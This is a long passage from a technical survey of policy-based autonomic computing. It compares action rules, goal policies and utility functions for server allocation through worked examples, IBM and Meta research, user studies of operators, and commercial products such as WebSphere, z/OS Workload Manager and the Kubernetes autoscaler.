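where w sets how gradually the value falls. With w = 2, three servers at 33.3 ms are worth 159 points to trading. That is still less than 300, so trading still gets none. With w = 5, they are worth 339, and trading keeps all three.

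However, on an ordinary day the gentler curve also makes the arbiter take the last batch server to speed up responses that were already within the limit. At 120 requests a second, two trading servers respond in 25 ms and score 731 points, and the remaining batch server adds 100, for a total of 831. Three trading servers respond in 16.7 ms and score 935. No value of w avoids both problems, because trading keeps its servers at 210 requests a second only if w is above about 3.9, and the batch jobs keep theirs at 120 only if w is below about 2.3.

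The following table shows the results for every level of demand. The last row uses the straight slope from 30 to 60 ms that the operator took from her weighted goals.

| Trading's utility function | One trading server | Two | Three | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff at 30 ms | up to 66 requests a second | 67 to 133 | 134 to 200 | above 200 |
| Curve, w = 2 | up to 60 | 61 to 121 | 122 to 205 | above 205 |
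| Curve, w = 5 | up to 51 | 52 to 106 | 107 to 212 | above 212 |
| Flat to 30 ms, then a straight slope | up to 69 | 70 to 139 | 140 to 241 | above 241 |

The gentler curve seemed to solve the problem at 210 but fails at 213. The straight slope does much better, since it keeps the batch server at 120 and doesn't take all of trading's servers until demand passes 241. But in every row trading eventually loses all its servers, and an operator can't tell that from a graph of any of the four functions.

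Just as at 250 requests a second, Rule A would keep all three servers assigned to trading throughout the overload, and the two goals would give the arbiter no basis for choosing. The operator could have predicted what Rule A does without knowing how fast a server is.

The result also depends on values that other people set. With w = 5, trading keeps its servers at 210 because 339 is more than 300. If the owner of the batch jobs raises the value of a server from 100 points to 115, the batch total becomes 345 and trading loses all its servers, even though trading's operator has changed nothing and may not hear about the increase.

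### Fan speeds that jump

IBM's cooling experiment produced abrupt changes in a data centre. The operator's policy was the function that multiplies the money saved on energy by a score for staying under a temperature limit, and the manager controlled the fans of two air-conditioning units. Kephart's group ran the fans at various speeds, measured energy use and temperature, and then calculated the best speeds for each limit:

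| Temperature limit | Fan speed, unit 1 | Fan speed, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 76 °F | 60% | 60% |
| 76 to 84 °F | off | above 60% |
| Above 84 °F | off | 60% |

When an operator raises the limit from 75 to 77 °F, one unit switches off and the other speeds up. The operator might have expected both fans to slow down a little. Every setting in the table is either off or at least 60 percent. If the units can't run more slowly than that, the manager can't gradually reduce cooling any further.

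The notes attached to Kephart's slides put the thresholds at 78 and 85 °F, with both units still running at 60 percent between them. In his separate test with a limit of 80.6 °F, running both units at 60 percent also came out best. That test used a much steeper temperature score than the charts beside the table, which may explain why its result differs from the table. If so, the steepness α, a number most operators would have no opinion about, helps determine whether an air conditioner runs at all.

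The notes also show that a small saving can cause such a jump. Compared with running both units at full speed, running both at 60 percent saves about $8,300 a year, and running only one saves about $9,800. An operator might pay the $1,500 a year to keep a second unit running in case the first one fails. But the function has no term for the value of a backup, so the manager switches the second unit off as soon as the temperature limit allows.

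Kephart's group then fitted "snorkels" to the lower half of the server racks, which changed the airflow to the machines. Although the policy stayed the same, the best setting moved from both units at 60 percent to one unit off and the other at 60, and the energy saving rose from 12 to 14 percent. Autonomic computing is meant to find such savings, which a fixed rule about fan speeds would have missed. But an operator who had learned from experience what the policy did would have had to relearn it.

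### Tracing an error back to its source

Kephart and Chess warned in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that policy errors would be hard to trace. They had no experiment to support this, but the three-server example suggests that they were right about utility functions. They also thought that autonomic systems would greatly reduce human error, but that the errors people still made in specifying goals would have much greater consequences.

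Suppose that demand is 120 requests a second, the utility function has its cliff at 30 ms, and the operator finds that trading has no servers. She knows that two would respond in 25 ms. At least three different faults produce this allocation:

| Fault | Value that trading's manager reports for 1, 2 and 3 servers | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster expects 210 requests a second | 0, 0, 0 | The forecaster |
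| The model assumes that a server completes 70 requests a second | 0, 0, 0 | The performance model |
| The owner of the batch jobs has set a server's value at 600 points | 0, 1,000, 1,000 | The batch jobs' utility function |

The arbiter receives identical numbers in the first two cases, so its records don't show which one occurred. To find out, the operator has to check the forecast and the predicted response times in trading's manager.

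She may well repair the wrong part. Seeing three zeros, she could reasonably decide that the 30 ms limit is too strict and raise it to 40. The predicted 33.3 ms is now acceptable, so trading gets all three servers and its customers are happy. But trading needs only two, so the batch jobs have stopped for no reason. When somebody repairs the forecaster, the mistaken 40 ms limit remains in the policy. At 140 requests a second, the arbiter then leaves trading with two servers and a response time of 33.3 ms, above the original 30 ms limit.

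With Rule A, a log entry would show a reading of 34 ms and a threshold of 30 ms. If the action was wrong, the cause is the reading, the threshold or the rule itself, and the operator can check each in a minute.

Kephart and Chess thought that engineers would have to help people specify goals correctly and make systems behave reasonably when people specified goals badly. They wanted extra validation of goals that are inconsistent, dangerous or impossible to meet with the available resources. In an overload, the system would tell operators what was wrong and offer alternatives. Unity had such an overload a year later, but Walsh and colleagues do not mention any alert to operators.

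### Showing the operator what will happen

Supporters of utility functions can reply that software can predict the manager's behaviour, so operators don't need to do it by hand. Kephart lists "what-if" modelling among the technologies that autonomic computing needs. The table of demand levels above is a small what-if display. An operator who saw it before switching the policy on would notice the last column immediately.

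The display works well here because only demand varies. If the batch jobs' values, the forecast and the speed of the servers can also change, the operator has to choose which combinations to look at, and she will tend to choose ones she has already thought of. A display also relies on a performance model. If it uses the manager's own model, it has the same errors, so its prediction will match the manager's decision even when both are wrong.

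A trial on the live system avoids that problem. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* suggests testing new managers in place, alongside established ones that do a similar job, and says that building test systems as large and complex as the real ones will be virtually impossible. Such a trial would have revealed Unity's behaviour only if demand had peaked during the trial.

Another approach is to show the operator the manager's reasoning. In *Enabling Policy-Driven Self-Management for Enterprise-Scale Systems*, Kumar, Cooper and colleagues describe Delta Air Lines' passenger information system, which handled about 9.5 billion events a year and had hundreds of variables. They doubt that anyone can list every rule for a system that large, and they found it very hard to write a utility function for one. Their software learns rules from past data and represents what it has learned as a Bayesian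 network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. An expert can inspect and correct the diagram.

Kumar and colleagues checked the diagrams on a simulation with one server and 16 variables and found sensible links, for instance between the lengths of the input and output queues. They chose a small simulation because they might not have been able to check a diagram with hundreds of variables, which is a serious limitation for a method aimed at airlines. In a larger simulation with 147 variables, they raised the models' accuracy from 92.3 to 95.4 percent by dividing the data into three parts and building a model for each. They did not test whether administrators could predict the system's behaviour from the diagrams.

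The administrator can also decide how much the software may do alone, because each rule carries a confidence value and only rules above her threshold run automatically. The published formula for this value gives the probability of finding the proposed settings when the system is in its goal state. An administrator would probably assume it gives the probability of reaching the goal state with those settings, which is what she wants to know.

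An invented example shows the difference. In 100 past observations, trading had two servers 90 times and met its target in 45 of them. It had three servers 10 times and met its target every time, so three servers are the safer choice. But of the 55 observations that met the target, 45 had two servers and 10 had three, so the formula gives two servers a confidence of 82 percent and three servers 18 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the software could automatically choose two servers but not three.

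### Hard limits

An operator can also keep the utility function and add hard limits that forbid the results she fears most. These limits apply no matter how much utility the manager could gain by breaking them, so she can rely on them without knowing the model or the forecast.

The limit is hard to choose. Suppose the operator requires trading to have at least one server. At 210 requests a second, with the cliff at 30 ms, the arbiter gives trading one server and the batch jobs two, which scores 200 points. One server completes only 100 requests a second, so trading keeps falling further behind and the limit protects almost nobody. A minimum of two fails in the same way. A minimum of three would work, but then the batch jobs would never run.

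She needs a limit that depends on the situation, such as "never take a server from trading while trading is slower than 30 ms". Trading would then keep the three servers it already had when demand passed 200. This limit is effectively an action policy, and it is easy to foresee for the same reason that Rule A is. But she has to anticipate the overload to write it, and then she could have repaired the utility function instead. Limits are still useful because a rough one can guard against several mistakes in the function, including ones she hasn't thought of.

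### Rules computed from a utility function

Software can also work out the function's decisions in advance and write them down as rules. Jung, Joshi and colleagues, in *Generating Adaptation Policies for Multi-Tier Applications in Consolidated Server Environments*, developed a method for this. They argue that a manager that calculates each decision when it is needed can make a system less predictable and harder for administrators to understand. Rules written by hand are predictable but hard to write and maintain. Their method has three steps:

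1. Software picks random workloads, up to the highest request rates that the service agreements allow.
2. For each workload, an optimizer looks for the configuration with the highest utility. It starts with the maximum number of copies of every program, each with a whole processor, and predicts response times with a queueing model. If the programs don't fit on the machines, it considers removing one copy or 5 percent of a processor, makes the reduction that frees the most processor time per unit of utility lost, and tries again.
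3. A learning program condenses the pairs of workload and configuration into a decision tree, which converts directly into nested if-then rules.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on up to four copies of an auction website. Only one of 20,000 random configurations scored higher than the one the optimizer chose. They then compared the rules with the optimizer on 100 new workloads. Rules learned from 3,000 workloads produced configurations with under 1 percent less utility than the optimizer's for two or three websites, and close to 4 percent less for four.

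In the three-server example, this method could produce four short rules, one for each cell in the first row of the demand table. The last would be "above 200 requests a second, no servers for trading". The operator would see this rule at once and could change "no servers" to "three servers", just as she could delete the odd last line of the list Das and colleagues computed for their power experiment.

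Real rule sets are longer. Jung and colleagues plot the number of rules on a chart whose scale runs to 1,000, and report that the number grows more slowly than the number of training workloads. Their sample rules compare request rates with thresholds such as 0.051189, and each action is a string of 30 letters and digits that encodes which program runs on which machine. They call the rules human-readable, and an operator can read each one, but reading hundreds of them would not show what the system does as a whole. It is more useful that the list of possible configurations is finite and known before deployment. An operator can have software search the list for any configuration that leaves trading short of servers.

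An operator who knows that the rules come within 4 percent of the best utility still can't predict how long users will wait, because configurations with almost the same utility can have very different response times. When Jung and colleagues shifted 5 percent of a processor from one website's web server to its database, total utility fell by 0.29 percent, but the website's average response time rose by 45 percent. Customers might not have noticed, because the targets were one to four seconds and responses in a related test took about a thirtieth of a second. They probably would notice such an increase in a system running close to its limits.

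How the rules handle an overload depends on which workloads the software sampled. If the service agreement caps trading at 200 requests a second, the software never examines 210. The last rule it learns gives trading three servers above 133 requests a second, so trading keeps all three at 210. If the cap is 240, the software finds that the function favors abandoning trading above 200 and writes a rule to do so. The learning program also prunes unusual cases to keep the list short, and these could include a rare overload.

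Finally, the rules become outdated when the model behind them does, so a change like the snorkels would require a new set. The optimizer took about 12 seconds per workload for two websites, so 3,000 workloads would take about ten hours in sequence. That is fast enough for a change planned weeks ahead but too slow for responding to a server failure.

### Large sets of rules

The effect of Rule A is easy to foresee partly because the operator has only one other rule. Even with two rules, the manager could move a server back and forth endlessly if she chose the thresholds badly. With more rules, the result can depend on something outside the policy, much as it depends on the forecast under a utility function.

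Aib and Boutaba demonstrated this in *PS* with a simulator they wrote for testing policies. They used the provider that hosts web applications, with its thirteen rules for each agreement. When an event triggers a rule, the rule joins a queue, and a component called the policy decision point chooses which rule runs next. The rules don't specify the order, which matters because several applications may need a server when few are free. If an application waits too long, it misses its promised availability and the provider pays a penalty.

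Aib and Boutaba ran 200 simulations in batches of five, changing only the way of choosing the next rule within each batch. Putting the largest expected penalty first earned the most profit in 43 percent of cases. Predicting which agreement would be violated first won 18 percent, first come, first served won 14 percent, and picking a rule at random won 13 percent. In one batch, the best method earned 1,900 percent more than first come, first served. A percentage that large can come from comparing with a profit close to zero, so the size of the gap means little. It matters more that different methods won in different cases, because an operator could know all thirteen rules and still not know whether the provider would make money.

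Aib and Boutaba found that even a simple agreement had too many adjustable numbers for an operator to compute the most profitable ones in advance. They recommend extensive simulation instead, which, like a what-if display for a utility function, depends on a realistic model. Their 200 runs, with agreements lasting six simulated months, took about 86 days of processor time.

A large rule set is still easier to examine after something has gone wrong, because a log can show which rules fired and when. In this case, though, an operator investigating a penalty might find that every rule fired when it should have but that the request for another server waited too long in the queue.

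## Experiments comparing policies with manual control

An operator may get better results with a policy than by hand, even if she can't foresee every decision her manager makes. Two experiments at IBM's Almaden Research Center in California tested this by having participants run a simulation through policies or by manual control.

### A simulated city

In *Policity*, Campbell, Kandogan and colleagues (2005) had people run a simulated city using either a policy interface or a graphical interface for manual control. Novices performed 50 percent better with policies, but their interaction workload, presumably the effort of operating the interface, was significantly higher.

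The 50 percent gain is relative to what novices achieved by hand, which may not have been much. A gain of that size would take a novice from 40 out of 100 to 60, but an expert who already scores 80 by hand could not improve by that much. The experiment also used a city rather than a real computing system, where an administrator's knowledge of databases and networks would have mattered.

The higher workload is a problem for IBM's case for autonomic computing, which rested partly on a shortage of skilled staff. If a policy takes more effort per system than manual control, an administrator can't look after more systems. But much of that effort probably comes at the start. As an invented example, suppose that setting up a policy takes 30 minutes and maintaining it takes 1 minute an hour, while manual adjustments take 10 minutes an hour. In a one-hour session, the policy takes 31 minutes and manual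 control takes 10. After about 3 hours and 20 minutes, the policy has taken less time overall, and over an eight-hour shift it takes 38 minutes against 80. Any short session would therefore exaggerate the workload of a policy meant to run for months.

Campbell and colleagues concluded that policies can make administrators substantially more productive but require some extra interaction. That conclusion is fair for novices.

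### A simulated online shop

A year later, Kandogan, Campbell and colleagues (2006), in *Policy-based Management of an E-commerce Business Simulation*, studied a task closer to real administration. Participants managed a simulated shopping website by hand and through policies. Policies gave better results overall, on both business and technical measures.

Participants performed significantly better with policies if they had first managed the site manually, but marginally worse at manual management if they had first used policies. Researchers usually call a difference marginal when it falls just short of statistical significance, so the second result could be due to chance.

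People who switched from manual control to policies improved, and by then they already knew the site. But if familiarity were all that mattered, people who switched from policies to manual control should have improved too, and they did slightly worse. Fatigue could explain that decline, but it should also have hurt the first group, unless what they had learned outweighed it. The most likely explanation is that the first group learned something about the site from manual control that people did not learn from using policies.

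In the three-server example, an operator who manually removes trading's second server at 120 requests a second would see the remaining server overload. After that, she would be unlikely to set Rule B's threshold at 26 ms.

Kandogan and colleagues also varied how detailed the policies were. Highly detailed policies marginally improved the technical measures but made no significant difference to the business ones. For a website, for example, response time would be a technical measure and profit a business one. A site can easily improve response time without increasing profit if its trades already meet their 30 ms limit. The result gives some support to the view that operators should state policies at a high level, though the extra detail may have had a business effect too small to reach significance.

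### Falling out of the loop

Kandogan and colleagues suggest that the decline in manual performance is a case of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people supervising an automated system lose track of what it is doing and then perform badly when they have to take over.

Barrett, Maglio and colleagues had warned of this in *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004), drawing on earlier research into automation. Operators who trust a system stop watching it closely. They also notice less because they are observing the system instead of acting on it, and designers tend to hide details they think operators no longer need. Operators' workload therefore falls in normal conditions and rises in a crisis, when they have to work out quickly what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

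Suppose demand passes 200 requests a second and the arbiter, following the utility function with the cliff, takes all of trading's servers. An operator who has moved servers by hand for months knows roughly how trading performs with three servers and can give it three back. An operator who has only watched the arbiter has to find out how trading performs with three while customers wait.

A firm that adopts autonomic computing removes the work that gives its operators this experience. The first people to write its policies will have learned by running the system manually, but their successors won't have. In *People and policies*, Barrett (2004) describes policy-driven systems as shifting substantial responsibility from people to systems. Barrett and colleagues, like Kephart and Chess, want software to recommend changes before it starts making them on its own. This gives operators practice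 in judging changes, at least for a while.

Manual control doesn't guarantee awareness either. Barrett and colleagues retell how an operator reformatted a backup disk because he assumed there was a second backup, which had in fact failed long before and never been repaired. The main database crashed during the reformatting, and the firm lost a significant amount of data. One administrator they observed said that if operating a system required understanding all of it, "we are lost".

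### Rules, goals or utility functions?

Both groups of researchers write only of "policies" in their abstracts, without specifying whether participants used rules, goals or utility functions. The results are only weak evidence of which kind they used. The benefit of manual experience fits action policies well, because someone who writes a rule has to know what each action does. But experience also helps with goals, because an operator has to know which targets the site can reach. Kandogan and colleagues describe the change from manual control to policies as a move from low-level to high-level control, which sounds more like goals.

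Knowing whether the participants in Policity used rules or goals would help anyone choosing between the types. The 50 percent gain is an argument for whichever type they used over manual work, but the other type might have done better or worse. Neither experiment compared one type with another.

The experiments testing Polus against rules, and computed rules against an optimizer, compared kinds of policy but involved no operators. There appears to be no published experiment in which operators ran the same system with an action policy, a goal policy and a utility function.

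Such an experiment would need to include unusual conditions. When demand in the three-server example rises from 50 to 120 requests a second, Rule A, the two goals and the utility function with the cliff all allocate two servers to trading, so a participant would see no difference between them. At 210 requests a second, where even three servers are too slow, the policies lead to different results. The researchers could ask participants to predict the allocation before seeing it. They could also plant an error in the demand forecast and time how long participants take to find it, since someone with a good average score may still be slow to trace a fault.

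### Manual control in practice

The benefit of a policy also depends on the manual method it is compared with, which in the city experiment was a graphical interface. Barrett and colleagues visited large computer service centres in the United States for three to five days at a time and recorded nearly 200 hours of video of people who ran databases and websites. They found that experienced administrators often preferred to type commands, which let them work on several tasks at once and examine different parts of a system quickly. Some also trusted the output more than what a graphical tool displayed.

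These administrators also automated parts of their own work. One had written scripts that regularly collected data from many databases, published status pages and raised alarms under certain conditions. Such a script is already close to an action policy. An experienced administrator with her own scripts would probably be harder for policies to outperform than a novice with a graphical interface. However, most of the administrators in the study lacked the skills or time to build most of the tools they needed. The comparison was fairer to the novices in Policity, since graphical tools tend to suit beginners.

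Manual changes could be slow and error-prone even with two people working together. Christine, a database administrator, had to move some tables to a new file system, which she had never done before. Her colleague Mike checked each command as they rehearsed on test servers. In the final rehearsal, a script failed because one of them had accidentally deleted a semicolon while editing it. They thought the script had created a faulty table and tried many commands to delete it, but the table did not exist. Restoring the system to its starting point took more than an hour.

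A policy might have prevented Christine's mistake with the semicolon. But Barrett and colleagues expect policies to introduce a different kind of error, in which the software interprets an instruction in a way the person didn't intend. They therefore want autonomic systems to make rehearsal easy, with test copies of the real system and a quick way to undo changes. Administrators already spend much of their time rehearsing, and can take a week to prepare a few commands.

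### Policies that rely on judgement

People also follow policies at work that they never expected software to carry out. Kandogan, Bailey and colleagues studied such policies in *Policy-based IT Automation* (2008), after observing and interviewing more than 30 administrators and others on 16 field visits. One storage designer, Ryan, divided shared storage among many customers. His policy was to give each customer the reliability, efficiency and room to grow it would have with the whole system to itself.

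This is a goal policy, but it doesn't specify how much performance is enough. He had to decide that from his knowledge of the equipment, existing allocations and typical workloads, and he often asked the customer for missing numbers.

One request, for 4 terabytes, named a host computer that Ryan could not find in his database. He searched by the storage port's identification number and found an entry whose host name differed by one letter. The database collected its data automatically from the storage devices, so software might well have used its host name rather than the one in the customer's typed spreadsheet. Ryan trusted the customer's version because he knew that the database sometimes recorded a network zone's name in place of the host's, and the customer had given the right port number. He also knew that he could check the devices themselves if necessary.

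Kandogan and colleagues conclude that organizations often leave policies vague on purpose and rely on people to interpret them. One episode can't show how common this is, and Ryan's policy might have been more precise if he had written it for a machine. Still, an arbiter with Ryan's goal would need a number for "enough" performance and a rule for conflicting records, and a developer would have to supply them if the operator didn't.

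### Revising a policy

The same laboratory's field studies found reasons to postpone even a scheduled patch. These findings led Kephart to expect that writing policies would be a "much more iterative process than many have imagined". An operator writes a rule, finds a case where it gives the wrong result, and revises it. Kephart thought that supporting such revision and the flexible interpretation of policies could keep researchers busy for years.

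With an action policy, the operator adds a clause for each exception. A utility function can handle some exceptions without a new clause, because its value reflects the reasons for and against acting.

As an invented example, suppose a patch is due on Monday. Restarting the system costs $900 in lost business on any day but Sunday, when it costs $100, and each day of delay adds $50 of security risk. Patching on Monday costs $900, while waiting six days until Sunday costs 100 + 6 × 50 = $400, so the manager waits. If attackers start to exploit the flaw and the risk rises to $200 a day, waiting costs 100 + 6 × 200 = $1,300, so the manager patches on Monday. It makes both decisions without the operator writing an exception.

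The operator still has to revise the utility function when it leaves something out. If she suspects that the patch will break an important program, the manager will install it anyway unless she adds a cost for that risk. Revisions can also have unintended effects. For example, if a weekday restart goes badly, she might raise its cost from $900 to $1,500 to make the manager more careful. The next time attackers exploit a flaw on a Monday, waiting until Sunday to restart still costs $1,300, which is now cheaper, so the manager leaves the system exposed for six days.

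## What operators of production systems are given to set

IBM put utility functions into commercial products, but operators did not have to write them. *Towards Commercialization of Utility-based Resource Allocation* (Das, Kephart and colleagues, 2006) reports building methods from the Unity prototype into two products: WebSphere Extended Deployment, which runs web applications on groups of servers, and Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator, which prepares servers and moves them between groups. Kephart and Das call utility functions a principled, practical and general way to represent objectives that users can specify, but users of these products specified something simpler. *Experience with Collaborating Managers* (Whalley, Tantawi and colleagues, 2006) describes the operator entering a response-time threshold and an importance value for each class of requests.

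### What WebSphere does with two numbers

WebSphere computes a utility for each class from those two settings. If τ is the threshold, p the expected response time and z the importance setting, then

utility = (τ − p) / τ, when p is at or below τ

utility = (τ − p) / τ × (100 − z) / 99, when p is above τ

The utility is 0 at the threshold, approaches 1 as responses get faster, and is negative when they are slower than the threshold. A low z means high importance, since z = 1 leaves the penalty for slowness at full size and z = 99 divides it by 99. WebSphere then tries to maximize the lowest utility of any class, whereas Unity's arbiter maximized a sum.

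Suppose Gold customers have a threshold of 30 ms and an importance (z) of 1, and Silver customers have a threshold of 60 ms and an importance of 50. In an overload, Gold's utility falls to −1 when its response time reaches 60 ms, and Silver's does so at about 179 ms. WebSphere therefore treats Gold at twice its threshold and Silver at about three times its threshold as equally bad. When both classes are within their thresholds, importance has no effect. An operator would have little trouble understanding the thresholds, but I doubt many could say what an importance of 50 does without seeing the formula.

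The developers' utility formula for WebSphere also has no lower bound, so the operator avoids the mistake that made Unity's arbiter abandon the trading application in an overload. The slower a class of requests gets, the lower its utility, and the more WebSphere gains by speeding it up.

### Converting utility into a probability

Tivoli had a different objective from WebSphere. It tried to minimize the probability that any application would break its service agreement. It relied on a plug-in for each application to supply that probability for every possible number of servers, whereas WebSphere supplied utilities. Redesigning both products around utility would have been cleaner, but Kephart explains that their release cycles did not align, so IBM needed an "evolutionary approach".

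Whalley and colleagues wrote a plug-in that makes the conversion in three steps:

1. WebSphere estimates the utility of the current number of servers, and of one and two more or fewer.
2. The plug-in fits a smooth curve, 1 − e^(a − bn), through those five values, where n is the number of servers.
3. It turns the curve into breach probabilities by fixing two points. The number of servers at which utility is exactly 0 gets a probability of 65 percent. The midpoint between the first two whole numbers of servers with positive utility gets 35 percent.

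Tivoli leaves an application's servers alone while its probability lies between 35 and 65 percent, unless another application is starved. As an invented example, suppose the fitted utility crosses zero at 2.4 servers:

| Servers | WebSphere's prediction | Breach probability | Tivoli's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Misses the threshold | 74% | Add a server |
| 3 | Meets the threshold | 49% | No change |
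| 4 | Meets it with more to spare | 23% | Take a server if another application needs one |

The 49 percent comes from two points that the plug-in's developers fixed, not from a count of breaches. An operator who sees it could reasonably conclude that customers will wait too long about half the time, but WebSphere predicts that they won't.

The conversion also loses information. A breach probability treats a slight breach and a severe one alike, so the overload problem that WebSphere's formula avoids can return one level up. Suppose applications A and B have three servers each, but A would need 9.5 to reach its threshold and B needs only 1.5. Moving one server from B to A would lower A's breach probability from 99.98 to 99.94 percent and raise B's from about 22 to 50 percent. Whalley and colleagues justify a move in one of their experiments by comparing the sums of the two probabilities. By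 that test, A should not get the server, however long its customers are waiting.

Chess, Kephart and colleagues (2005), in *Dynamic Collaboration in Autonomic Computing*, called the change from utilities to breach probabilities "a small but interesting difference". They were mainly interested in which manager should know the terms of the service agreements. Whalley and colleagues leaned towards utilities as the more general option, but wanted more experience before deciding.

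The operator also had new work, because WebSphere's server groups could overlap and contain different kinds of machines, while Tivoli's clusters could do neither. She had to create several Tivoli clusters for some WebSphere groups and enter which clusters belonged to which groups. Whalley and colleagues concede that this makes the structure hard to understand from within Tivoli.

### Approving each move

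Tivoli has a semi-automatic mode, in which it recommends a change and waits for an administrator to approve it. Whalley and colleagues used this mode in two tests with four servers and a target of 400 ms.

In the first, two servers handled 55 clients within the target. At 750 seconds the load rose to 60 clients and response time passed 400 ms. Tivoli recommended a third server 40 seconds later. The administrator accepted after another 105 seconds, and preparing the server took 262 more. Customers would have waited nearly seven minutes for the third server, and human approval accounted for about a quarter of that.

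The second test had two groups, A and B, with two servers each and no spares. When A's load rose, Tivoli recommended taking a server from B, then recommended adding one to A only after the removal had finished. Although the administrator accepted each recommendation within about five seconds, A got its server more than ten minutes after its load rose. In a real data centre, someone who saw only the first recommendation would have had to know about A's load to understand why B should lose a server.

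Adding servers to a group makes WebSphere's estimates fluctuate temporarily, which could trigger another move. For a set period after each change, the plug-in therefore reports invented probabilities: 100 percent with fewer servers, 50 percent with the current number and 0 with more. Tivoli then leaves the group's servers in place unless another group is badly short of them. This is a sensible fix, but it adds another influence on the allocation that is not reflected in the threshold or the importance.

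A final run, with 15 to 100 clients, went overnight without approvals. Tivoli requested more servers as clients increased, and the servers arrived about five minutes after each decision. Whalley and colleagues call the run successful and plot the numbers of clients and servers, but they give no response times.

### Goals that follow the system

Later WebSphere documentation shows what operators found hard about even these two settings. *Service policies, work classes, and routing policies*, on SetGetWeb, a website that reproduces IBM's manuals, lists seven levels of importance, from Lowest to Highest, and warns that rating all work as Highest can create a bottleneck. Operators can also set percentile goals, such as completing 95 percent of requests within 1,000 ms. The page describes an option to create a task for the operator when the system keeps missing a goal.

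IBM's *Tuning the Intelligent Management cell* advises operators to check their goals against measured performance. If the goal is 200 ms and the average service time is 300 ms, it suggests changing the goal to 500 ms. This is good advice for a system that maximizes its lowest utility. With a 200 ms goal and the highest importance, a class that can do no better than 300 ms scores −0.5 at best. Under the formula that Whalley and colleagues published, every other class of that importance could then run up to 50 percent over its own threshold without lowering the overall score. But the new goal reflects what the system can do, and an operator who still wants 200 ms has no setting in which to record that.

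Some operators don't know what goal to set, because finding a reasonable one takes load testing. SetGetWeb's *Configure service policies without response time goals* documents an option for them that uses only importance. The product calculates a utility between −1 and +1 from the fraction of time that requests spend waiting. Utility is 0 when that fraction equals the class's "relative importance", which runs from 0 for very high importance to 1 for very low. When utility is below 0, the product tries to start another copy of the application. The option applies to every service policy or to none.

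This contains a response-time goal that the operator never sees, though it looks like the easiest setting. In the three-server example, a request takes 10 ms to process and spends the rest of its response time waiting. At 50 requests a second with all three servers, trading responds in 12 ms, so waiting is 17 percent of the response time. If the operator rates trading near the top, at 0.1, and the product measures waiting in the same way, the utility is negative and the product tries to add still more capacity. To match her 30 ms limit, she would have to rate trading at 0.67, which is nearer the bottom of the scale than the top.

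### Mainframes and databases

IBM's mainframes had used the same pair of settings for years. Staff once tuned these machines through low-level controls such as dispatching priorities, which determine which work gets the processor first. With z/OS Workload Manager, according to IBM Redbooks, the operator defines performance goals and gives each a business importance, and the system decides how much processor time and other resources the work receives.

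IBM's *Response time* tells operators to specify a response time goal as an average or a percentile. The goal covers the time that work spends under the system's control, not end-to-end time, so a customer on a slow network can wait five seconds while the system meets a one-second goal.

The goal-based system also has some fixed priorities. Watson & Walker, a firm that writes for mainframe staff, describe a built-in class called SYSSTC, which has no goal of the usual kind and runs at a dispatching priority of 253 or 254. It suits essential system programs, but certain long-running programs also go there by default if nobody assigns them elsewhere, so an unimportant one can end up near the front of the queue.

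Operators can override the manager by moving work into a different class. In 2004 Watson & Walker sold a tool that showed, among other things, when operators did this. In the company's example, an operator puts interactive users into the class meant for CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software, and the installation could miss its goals as a result. The company recommends giving operators some classes of their own, which seems wiser than forbidding them to move work.

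IBM extended the approach beyond the mainframe with Enterprise Workload Manager. In an IBM example, brokerage buyers have the highest importance and a goal of completing 80 percent of their requests within 1 second, while stock quotes have medium importance and a goal of 80 percent within 10 seconds. The remaining 20 percent of requests in each class could take a minute without violating the goal. *Automated Provisioning using Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator and Enterprise Workload Manager* (Winkelbauer and Buzzetti, 2007) pairs the product with Tivoli.

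Oracle uses a very similar form for its databases. On a screen described in Oracle's *Description of the illustration cc12102_edit_perf_policy_1.png*, an operator can edit the rank and response-time objective of each class of work. The sales class ranks High, with an objective of 0.1 seconds and a current value of about 0.042. Each class also has a "Measure Only" box, which makes the software monitor the class without managing it, so the operator can see how far the class is from its objective before letting the software act.

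### Targets and limits in the cloud

Cloud operators mostly set a target and a range. Kubernetes' Horizontal Pod Autoscaler changes the number of running copies of a program. The operator chooses a measurement, a target value, and a minimum and maximum number of copies. The autoscaler then computes

copies needed = current copies × measured value / target value

and rounds up. With two copies at 90 percent processor use and a target of 60 percent, it runs three. The operator can also limit how quickly the number changes. By default, the autoscaler waits five minutes before it acts on a lower figure.

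The formula is a crude performance model. It assumes that the measurement falls in proportion as copies are added, which is roughly true of processor use but not of response time. If the operator uses it for trading with her 30 ms target, at 190 requests a second two servers respond in 200 ms, so the formula gives 2 × 200 / 30, or 14 servers. Three would be enough, with a response time of 27.3 ms. If she has set a maximum of three, the autoscaler goes straight to the right number despite the model's error, which she may not know about.

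Amazon's service for scaling groups of servers offers both step-scaling and target-tracking policies. With target tracking, the operator sets a target, such as 50 percent average processor use, and the service creates the thresholds and chooses the size of each change. The operator can prevent a target-tracking policy from removing servers. The group's minimum and maximum size apply to both kinds of policy.

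| System | What the operator writes | What the software decides | What she can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSphere with Tivoli | Thresholds and importance | How to divide requests and servers | Each server move, in semi-automatic mode |
| z/OS Workload Manager | Goals and importance | How much resource work gets | The class that work belongs to |
| Oracle's database manager | Response times and ranks | How to manage each class | Whether to manage a class at all |
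| Kubernetes autoscaler | A target | How many copies to run | Minimum, maximum and speed of change |
| Amazon target tracking | A target | Thresholds and size of each change | Group size, and whether to remove servers |
| Amazon step scaling | Thresholds and changes | Very little | Group size, and every number in the rule |

### Where operators do write weights or rules

In most of these products, operators set goals and limits, and any utility function is internal. WebSphere is the best example, because its utility function is published and its operators never have to work with it. Amazon's step scaling is an exception, since customers write the rule themselves.

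The Kubernetes scheduler, which decides which machine a program runs on, is another exception. An operator can list preferences for certain machines and give each a weight from 1 to 100. For each machine, the scheduler adds up the weights of the preferences that the machine satisfies and combines the total with its own scores. The operator is therefore setting a small utility function. This is somewhat easier than usual because each preference is either satisfied or not, so she doesn't have to define a curve, but she still has to decide how much each preference matters relative to the others.

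Engineers who use Rebalancer, Meta's framework for allocating servers, placing programs and routing traffic, do have to state objectives, because they use it to set up optimization problems. In a 2024 paper for the OSDI systems conference, Meta's engineers reported that practitioners struggled to translate real policies into the precise formulas that optimizers require. They built a higher-level specification language so that users could describe what they wanted without writing the mathematics. Unlike with WebSphere's two settings, users still define the objective themselves.

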